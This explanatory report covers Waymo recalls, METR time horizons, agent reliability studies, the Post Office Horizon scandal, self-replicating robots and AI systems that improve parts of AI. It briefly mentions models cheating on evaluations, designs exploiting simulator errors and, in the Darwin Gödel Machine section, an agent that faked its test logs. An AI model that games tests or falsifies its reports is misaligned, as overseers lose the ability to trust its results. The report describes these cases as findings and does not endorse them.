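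Two more recalls followed in the spring and summer of 2026. The first covered cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty taxi had driven into floodwater in San Antonio. The second came after cars had entered closed motorways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible reasons: the car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Better sensors alone wouldn't fix the latter, which is a fault in how the software weighs one danger against another.

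Waymo recorded eight more cases of cars in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, then restricted where the cars could go, but recorded another three on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. None caused a collision or an injury. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from its motorways and that the company stopped using motorways throughout the United States. The crash comparison can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on motorways, because its human benchmark excludes motorway driving.

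On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over a collision in May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes how a car stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the signal correctly but didn't keep the instruction in force once the officer was out of sight. Each of the two November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. All of Waymo's cars can share the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misunderstands a signal affects only one car. A successful correction can also reach the whole fleet within days.

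### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. It collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software and related technical fields, and records or estimates how long they take human experts. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

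The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the probability of success, t the length of the task in human time, h the 50% horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, one sets P to 0.8 and solves for t, which gives h divided by 4^(1/b). The two horizons therefore describe the same curve at different points. If b is small, success declines slowly with length, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one.

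*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. These values imply that b is about 0.83. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five, instead of one in two, can therefore give it tasks only about a fifth as long. If a failure were equally likely in every hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. It is probably shorter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a model can fail at a short task that requires something it can't do.

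On the same curve, 95% success would correspond to tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% to tasks of about 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish these values, and they only illustrate how quickly task length shrinks as the required success rate rises. A measurement at 99% would need far more tasks, and a few with faulty scoring would be enough to spoil it. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

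The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while many jobs have neither, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of what an employee does in two days. It also doesn't mean that the model runs for 16 hours. The results depend in part on how evaluators treat runs in which a model cheats. The horizon is also a limited measure of reliability because it averages over many tasks. A 50% success rate could mean that the model always completes half the tasks and never the others, or that it completes each task half the time.

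### The same task five times

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to repeat each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline customer service agent that can change bookings and issue refunds.

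The team scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeds, and averages these scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because both are predictable. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task. Both are 80% accurate, but a user of the first can learn which tasks not to give it. The second is almost certain to complete a task at least once in five attempts, but has only about a one-in-three chance of completing it all five times, and the user can't know in advance which attempts will fail.

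Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but an overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

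The variation occurred even though the team set most of the models to choose the most probable token every time, a setting that reasoning models don't offer. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference may change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the run can then take a different course. An agent can therefore give two different answers to the same request even if every chip followed its instructions exactly.

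The researchers also deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data, and reworded the instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats, but some did markedly worse when only the wording had changed. Recent models' stated confidence in their results matched their average success rate better than earlier models' did. On GAIA, though, they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task may match its average success rate, but this doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

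Serious rule violations in τ-bench were rare, and the newest models committed the fewest violations overall. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average score.

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and a different scaffold might have given other results. Another language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. When the faulty tasks were included, agents looked overconfident partly because the answer key marked correct work as wrong.

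Tests of this size also can't demonstrate very high reliability. If an agent succeeded in all 825 attempts (five runs of 165 tasks), its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 275, with 95% confidence. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. An assistant that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can be useful to a programmer who reads its code before using it, but not to a company that lets it issue refunds unsupervised.

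### When a court presumes that the computer is right

For years the Post Office in Britain treated its computer records as correct, and the law made it hard for anyone to show otherwise. In 1999 it began to introduce Horizon, a computer system for branch accounts. Subpostmasters, who run many of the branches, soon found that Horizon was showing shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office demanded that they make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. It could bring these cases itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

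Until 1999, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed that courts instead presume a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that the Post Office supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The new rule took effect in the same year that Horizon arrived. Courts had convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before then, and Computer Weekly puts the subsequent increase in convictions at 766%.

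A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the system's records. A subpostmaster who didn't know what had gone wrong could hardly say which records to ask for. The presumption lasted in these cases until 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. They proved in 2019 that Horizon was not robust and could create false shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an 'outcome'*. By then courts had convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in a 2024 Act.

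The presumption can mislead a court even when a system is very reliable. In a hypothetical network, 10,000 branches each produce an account every week, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account in 10,000. The software is right 99.99% of the time, but it still creates 52 false shortfalls a year. If 52 branches a year also have real thefts, half of the shortfalls that investigators see are false. The effect is general because prosecutors pick accounts that look wrong, and software errors are far more common among those than among accounts in general.

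The presumption remained in force after the scandal. The UK government asked for views on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 the legal reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), on an amendment that would have made computer evidence meet set requirements before a court could admit it. The presumption still applied when the House of Lords debated the matter on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, rather than through a new statute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

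Such a change might help defendants challenge computer evidence, but it would leave the presumption in place. In the same debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron called the change a "quick fix". She asked how people could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it, and warned that the presumption makes even less sense for AI systems that hallucinate. Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program it had used before Horizon.

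## Robots that assemble, copy or design robots

Robots on factory lines already assemble other robots, and a few laboratory machines have made copies of themselves. In all these cases somebody else supplied the parts that are hardest to make, so it matters how much of the new robot existed before the first robot started work. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 summer study, gives the extreme example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished twin, which would make reproduction very simple.

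### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Some people have argued that machines can't reproduce. One argument is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as when an assembly line makes cars, which can't make assembly lines. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to make a duplicate. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

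In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a scheme that escapes both objections. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it, given enough parts
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The constructor follows the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then copies the description, and the controller puts the copy into the new machine and switches that machine on. The new machine has everything the old one had, including the instructions for making a third.

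The machine must follow the description to build its offspring, and copy it so that the offspring can reproduce too. The copier duplicates the instructions symbol by symbol without interpreting them, so they don't have to describe themselves, which avoids an endless series of descriptions. Living cells also use their instructions in both ways, reading DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

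The offspring would inherit whatever is in the description, including any changes. Von Neumann left largely open whether such machines could improve over generations.

Von Neumann described a physical self-copying machine only informally. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up and checks whether its instructions call for it. If so, it attaches the part, and otherwise it throws the part back. For a rigorous proof, he used a mathematical grid in which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern of squares that could build a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid and pass on its instructions.

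The proof removes the logical objections, but NASA points out that the grid is very different from a workshop. An object can move only if the pattern erases it in one place and recreates it in another, and every square has to change at the same instant. The physical version is easier to picture, but it assumes a supply of ready-made parts that are already fairly complex.

### Closure

The NASA study team designed a factory that would start on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and use lunar soil to build more of itself without being given finished parts. A system's closure is the share of its own needs that it can meet. The team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information, so a factory that makes all its parts but depends on operators on Earth lacks full closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that full closure also requires the factory to make everything it uses to produce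 those parts, including its tools.

Tools make the problem harder because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose that every part requires, on average, r further parts that the factory didn't already have. A factory that starts with N parts then needs

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

parts in total, provided that r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the design doubles in size, and at r = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team thought that it would end, because machines consist of a limited range of parts, such as shafts, wires and motors, and one machine tool can make many of them. This is a good argument that some closed set of machines exists, but it doesn't show that a small one does.

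The team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element it needs. The answer depends heavily on the factory's composition, for which the team tried three estimates:

| Assumed composition of the factory | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of product, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg |
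| US industry as a whole | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the materials. Nearly all the effort goes into the last few per cent, so the team suggested that importing them from Earth might be cheaper. Such imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", are typically microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Closure by mass can overstate how self-sufficient a factory is, because a processor that weighs a few grams hardly affects the percentage, but the factory can't run without it. The calculation also covers only whether the elements are available, not whether the factory could turn them into a working bearing or chip. The team still judged self-replicating factories credible in theory and in engineering practice, and recommended starting with a robot that assembles copies of itself from supplied parts.

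### Copies made from supplied parts

In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a robot that could build a copy of itself from ready-made cubes. Each cube was about 10 centimetres wide and split diagonally into two halves that could swivel against each other, with electromagnets on the faces. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up loose cubes from fixed supply points and stacked them into a second tower, which could do the same. The copy took about two and a half minutes. This is self-replication, but each cube already contained its motor, magnets, processor and program. The researchers also refilled the supply points, and the base plate provided power.

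RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a 3D printer that prints plastic parts for another printer of the same kind. The first version produced a working copy in 2008. It could print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The motors, electronics and metal rods came from suppliers, and a person had to assemble the copy.

Xenobots come closer to von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts. They are small clusters of frog cells that swim by beating hair-like cilia, and are robots only in a loose sense because they contain no computer. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots in a dish of loose frog stem cells pushed the cells into piles, and that large enough piles grew into new swimming xenobots within about five days. The process died out after two generations at most. The researchers then searched for a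 better shape with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best. The search produced a C shape, which extended the process to as many as four generations. Researchers had to cut the first C-shaped xenobots by hand and provide fresh cells for each generation. These cells were also far more capable than any electronic module, because frog cells can already stick together and grow cilia.

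### Robots that grow by absorbing modules

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University studied robots that grow and repair themselves with parts from their surroundings or from other robots (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Lipson, who had worked on the Cornell cubes, led the work. Under the team's definition of robot metabolism, a robot may receive only energy and robot parts from outside, and the only machines that may physically help it are other robots made of the same parts.

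The module, called a Truss Link, is a bar 28 centimetres long that can extend to 43. Magnets at its ends let it attach to other bars at many angles. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66% faster on a slope. In another experiment, a tetrahedron dropped a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it had found.

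An operator controlled all of these physical experiments from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed sequence of movements. The team's definition allows this because it excludes only physical help. Under NASA's three kinds of closure, though, the robots depended on a person for information. They were also hard to steer. Over 37 attempts at the fold, the team made adjustments such as moving and tilting the obstacle and flattening the carpet. After the last adjustment, the operator needed six tries to form the first tetrahedron.

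The team simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, in which the bars received random commands, to see what would happen without an operator. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of runs, but a tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues reason that longer runs would have produced one, since the operator had managed it, and that the bars could therefore "grow" even by moving randomly. The operator's success shows that the necessary sequence of movements is possible, but not how long random movements would take to produce it.

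The experiment that came closest to reproduction used one robot to help make another. A tetrahedral robot with a walking stick stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a triangle and a star by the point where they met. The loose ends then moved together to form a new tetrahedron. The team tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and the final arrangement worked in three of ten attempts. Operator errors, low batteries and lost wireless connections caused many of the failures.

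People built each bar from standard components, using more than $200 worth of materials. A robot can grow by absorbing bars, and a damaged one can recover, but neither process makes new bars. Once the robots have used up the loose bars, one can grow only if another shrinks. Wyder and colleagues regard applications as distant. They plan to add sensors and learned controllers, which would let the robots work without an operator, but people would still have to make the bars.

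### Bodies designed by AI

In the experiments with cubes and bars, people designed the modules. In 2000, Lipson and Jordan Pollack, then at Brandeis University, had automated the design step. Their evolutionary algorithm began with empty designs and made random changes, such as adding bars, motors and simple artificial neurons. It simulated how far each design could move, and varied the best ones over hundreds of generations. A 3D printer made the bodies of three of the robots, and the researchers inserted the motors. All three moved, though two covered much less ground than in simulation. One was a tetrahedron that dragged itself along, and the walking tetrahedron at Columbia uses a similar mechanism.

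Recent work uses newer AI methods but keeps this division of labour. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took a small jumping robot they had designed and let a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates images, reshape some of its parts. The model proposed 500 shapes, and the researchers tested them in simulation and used the best to guide the next round. After five rounds, they 3D-printed the result. The new robot jumped about 60 centimetres on average, 41% higher than the original. The researchers had chosen the mechanism and decided which parts the model could change. They also compared the new robot with their own earlier design, so we can't tell from this result whether the model would beat the best human designers.

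Also in 2025, Kriegman's group at Northwestern University reported legged robots made from identical modules, each a single jointed leg with its own motor, battery and computer. A search program looked for good ways to combine the legs into a body, and people built some of the designs and tested them on rough ground outdoors. The robots could keep moving after losing a leg because each module can work by itself.

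Tests on real hardware are essential because a design program may exploit errors in the simulator. People designed the shapes in the Columbia tests, but the measurements still show how large these errors can be. In simulation, the triangle crawled 0.34 body lengths per movement cycle, slightly more than the tetrahedron, so a program that relied on the simulator would have chosen the triangle. On carpet, however, the triangle crawled only 0.06 body lengths per cycle, while the tetrahedron crawled 0.27.

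In the terms used for AI software, designing a better body improves one component of a robot. None of these robots designed or built its own successor. Ordinary computers ran the search, using a procedure and a score that people had chosen.

### Factories where robots make robots

The best-known example of robots building robots on an industrial scale is at the Japanese manufacturer FANUC. Press reports since the early 2000s have described a plant near Mount Fuji where robots assemble about 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. These figures are old and came from the company. The 30-day figure describes how long production can continue between human visits, and people designed both the robots and the production line.

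Another Japanese company, Yaskawa Electric, uses AI-equipped robots to do some of the work of assembling other AI robots at a factory that entered full operation in July 2026, according to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026). The robots can plan their movements from a broad instruction. When one fails to fasten a screw, it tries again by itself, which has reportedly raised the success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%. If a product had 100 screws and the failures were independent, the chance of fastening them all without help would rise from 37% to at least 90%, so up to one product in ten might still need attention.

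Humanoid robots do less of the work of making humanoids than the publicity suggests. The Chinese company UBTECH began production on 12 September 2026 at a plant in Liuzhou that it presents as "robots building robots". Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* reports that UBTECH's humanoids load, stack and carry materials there. For final assembly, the plant uses robot arms designed to work near people, rotating worktables, driverless vehicles and power-assist manipulators. The manipulators are lifting aids that a worker normally guides by hand, so people probably still do some of the assembly.

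Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* gives the plant's annual capacity as 10,000 robots and its top speed as one every ten minutes. These figures are consistent, since making 10,000 robots at that speed would take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for about 208 days. Both figures come from the company's own announcement and describe capacity rather than actual output.

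Other projects were still plans when the companies announced them. In March 2025, Figure AI announced a factory called BotQ. It said the factory would initially be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year and that its own robots would help build them. FANUC America (2026) plans to spend $90 million on a building in Michigan for a "potential expansion" of robot production. It expects to finish the building in late 2027 and add 225 jobs.

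People and outside suppliers still do much of the work behind such factories:

- **Design.** Engineers develop each new model, the production line and most of the software. UBTECH built its plant jointly with Siemens Digital Industries Software.
- **Components.** A UBTECH vice president told Global Times that it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components without China's supply chain, unless the company gave up its cost advantages entirely.
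- **Running the plant.** Yaskawa's site in Kočevje, Slovenia, employs 215 people, according to EIN Presswire's *Yaskawa makes Kočevje its leading European robotics base with new investment*. The head of Yaskawa's Slovenian company said that a robotics firm should automate as much production as possible, and that the site's latest expansion would create no new jobs.
- **Business decisions.** Managers decide what to make, how much of it and for whom.

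The robots in all these factories "build themselves" in the weakest sense, by assembling other robots to a human design. The Liuzhou humanoids barely qualify, since they mostly carry the parts.

### What it would take to make a motor

An electric motor is a useful test of closure because almost every robot needs several. A typical servo motor, the kind that moves a robot's joint, has a steel shaft on ball bearings, copper windings around a core of thin steel sheets, strong permanent magnets, and an encoder that measures the shaft's angle. A robot that assembles motors from these parts has automated only the last step of making them.

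The magnets usually contain neodymium, one of the rare-earth metals. Miners dig up the ore, and a plant crushes it and dissolves it in acid. Neodymium is chemically so similar to neighbouring rare earths that separating them can take hundreds of stages, in which the metals pass between two liquids. Another plant turns the purified compound into metal by passing a current through a bath of molten salt. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron and grinds the alloy to a fine powder. It then presses the powder in a magnetic field, bakes it into a solid block, cuts it to shape and coats it against corrosion.

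The copper wire requires a mine, a smelter and a drawing mill, and its insulation requires a chemical plant. The encoder contains a chip, which requires extremely pure silicon and a factory whose machines print patterns far finer than a hair. Those machines contain parts from many specialised suppliers. Somebody also has to generate the electricity, make the acids and replace worn tools.

Nearly all of these crushers, pumps, presses and mills run on electric motors. Full closure would mean this network could make its own replacement motors, and everything else it uses, without people. NASA observed that the world's industrial economy already makes all its own machines, but with people running it. The study left open how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

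## Published systems in which AI improved part of an AI

Researchers have used AI to improve many parts of AI systems, including the layout of a network, the chips it runs on, the code around it, its training data and its weights. Most of their systems use some version of the same loop:

1. Propose a change to the part.
2. Run the changed version, for example by training a network or executing a program.
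3. Score the result with an evaluator, the test or scoring program that decides whether the change counts as an improvement.
4. Keep the best versions and repeat the process from there.

The loop can work even if nobody understands why a change helps, but developers must be able to run many trials, and the evaluator must measure the right thing. The winner's score also tends to overstate how good it is, because some versions score highest partly by luck. Suppose that no change has any effect, and that scores vary at random along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 8 versions will seem 1.4σ better than the original, the best of 80 will seem 2.4σ better, and the best of 1,000 will seem 3.2σ better. Developers therefore need to retest the winner on tasks that the search didn't use.

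Such a loop could contribute to recursive self-improvement if the improved part helps propose, run or score later changes, but otherwise the loop only produces a better product.

### Layouts for networks and chips

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks, such as the number and size of the filters in each layer. The system trained each proposed network to recognise objects in small images and measured its accuracy on images it hadn't trained on. It then adjusted the controller to make high-scoring descriptions more likely. After 12,800 attempts, the best network was about as accurate as the best human designs of the time. People had chosen the task, the scoring method and the possible layers. The best network could classify images but not design networks, so it didn't help with the next search.

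Much of the success attributed to architecture search came from people, who had already narrowed the options to layouts that were likely to work. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked layouts at random from such a set and stopped training the unpromising ones early. This did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks.

AlphaChip, another Google system, arranges the parts of a chip. Designers have to place large blocks of circuitry, such as memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in less than six hours. Google has used it for several generations of its tensor processing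 units (TPUs), the chips it uses to train its AI models.

Other chip researchers disputed the results. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built an open version of the system. They found that a commercial tool usually produced better layouts, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Igor Markov of the chip-software company Synopsys argued that the *Nature* paper left out details needed to reproduce the work. After investigating, *Nature* published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand.

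Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in November 2024 that the San Diego team hadn't run the same method. They said the team had skipped AlphaChip's initial training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. These objections to the San Diego test are serious, but they don't independently confirm Google's claims. Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the designs are secret. Google reports that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of its sixth-generation TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts. Better TPUs could speed up the training of later AI systems, including AlphaChip itself, but the size of any speedup can't be worked out from wire length alone.

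### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, it puts some earlier programs into a prompt and asks Gemini, Google's language model, for specific edits. A fast version of Gemini supplies many suggestions, and a larger, slower version supplies fewer but better ones. The system tests each edited program, starting with quick tests to avoid spending much time on bad ones. It keeps the best programs and some that are merely different, because a weaker program may later be a better starting point.

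One of AlphaEvolve's results shortened Gemini's own training. A TPU multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers) by splitting them into tiles that fit in its fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' dimensions. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose tile sizes for one important matrix multiplication operation, scoring each candidate by its running time on real chips. Google collected matrix sizes from actual use, used half of them in the search and tested the winning rule on the other half. In their white paper, Alexander Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule. It reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, and the optimisation took days instead of months.

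The two percentages differ because the operation is only one part of training. A 23% speed-up shortens the operation by about 19%, so an overall saving of 1% means the operation took up roughly 5% of the training time. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it slightly simplified a TPU circuit. Google measured all of these savings itself.

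AlphaEvolve's results feed into the next round, because a later Gemini can propose the edits. But Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and estimate that each cycle takes months. If ten successive cycles each cut training time by another 1%, the total saving would be about 10%. A shorter training run also doesn't make the model better at proposing edits, unless Google uses the saved time for more training. And because people choose the problems and write the programs that score the answers, AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose answers a program can score.

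### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published later in May 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, unlike AlphaEvolve, which doesn't edit its own search program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was useful. Practical agents can't produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

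The process starts with an archive of one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent reads records of its failed tasks, proposes an improvement to its own code and implements it. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The new agent doesn't have to score better than its parent, so the search can return to an old branch when a promising one stops improving.

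After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits were ordinary engineering, such as adding tools to view part of a file and replace an exact piece of text, or having the agent generate several solutions and choose among them.

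The search picked agents by their scores on the same tasks used for the final figures, so those figures are probably a little too high. But if 80 agents each had a 20% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the luckiest would score only about 27% on average.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better agents were better at improving agents. In one comparison, the original agent made all the edits, and the best score on SWE-bench was 39% instead of 50%. This is direct evidence that the improvements helped in later rounds, but the 11-point gap is not conclusive, because chance alone often produces differences of five points on a test of 200 tasks. In another comparison, the system dropped the archive and always edited the latest agent, and the score reached only 23%.

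The loop changed only the scaffold. The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and the benchmark. The benchmark is a weak point in any such system, and in a related experiment an agent faked its test logs. Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The edits made better use of a fixed model, and it is unclear how much such edits can improve performance before the model becomes the limit.

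### Learning rules and training data

A learning rule determines how an AI system changes its weights after each batch of experience, and people normally design it. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine discover one for reinforcement learning, and published the result in *Nature* in October 2025. They represented the rule as a neural network and used it to train a population of agents on 57 Atari video games. An outer loop then adjusted the rule so that agents trained with it would score higher. It calculated which small adjustments would do this, rather than guessing at changes and keeping the best.

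The discovered rule beat the leading human-designed ones on the Atari games. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games that the discovery process hadn't used, so it had not merely adapted to Atari. A version discovered on 103 games and other simulated environments did better still on new tasks. People chose the games, the scores and the method of the outer loop. The agents trained with the new rule could play games but did not design learning rules, so they did not speed up the search for another rule.

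In SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, a language model writes its own training data. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT gave the model a passage of text and had it write notes, such as a list of the passage's implications. They then trained a copy of the model on the notes and asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. When the notes improved the answers, the team trained the model to write more like them.

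The original model, with 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it achieved with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

SEAL therefore improved one step of its own learning, and the improved note-writing helped with passages it hadn't seen. People still supplied the questions used for evaluation. The gains also didn't accumulate reliably. As the model learned one passage after another, its answers to questions about earlier passages got worse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

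### A-Evolve-Training

The systems above improved one part at a time. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, involves choosing data, training methods and settings together. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that made these choices over four rounds for a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The model competed in a public contest on logic puzzles that require finding a hidden rule, in areas such as algebra and bit manipulation.

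People first built and checked a complete training setup. In each round, eight identical AI agents received copies of it. One agent ran the setup unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the data and training code, ran the training on clusters of GPUs, fixed failures and recorded the results. Another agent read a summary of all the results and wrote the search plan for the next round, under rules it couldn't alter.

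In an earlier version, specialist agents for data, training and testing passed unfinished work to each other, like a human team. Shi and colleagues think this version failed because uncontrolled differences built up along with the intended changes. In the final design, every round restarted from the human-built setup, and only the search plan, which listed recommended settings and dead ends, carried over.

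| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the model eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. In the third round, the agents had raised the internal score sharply, mainly on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The planning agent then directed the fourth round toward changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score, such as a better balance between types of puzzle.

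Shi and colleagues regard this change of strategy as more important than the score because the system revised what it counted as evidence. That description is fair, but the system had a strong hint, since its fixed rules already gave the leaderboard priority over the internal score and required it to watch the gap between the two. The loop also consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the final score isn't a fully independent test. They acknowledge that the finding rests on one unreplicated campaign with one base model and one benchmark.

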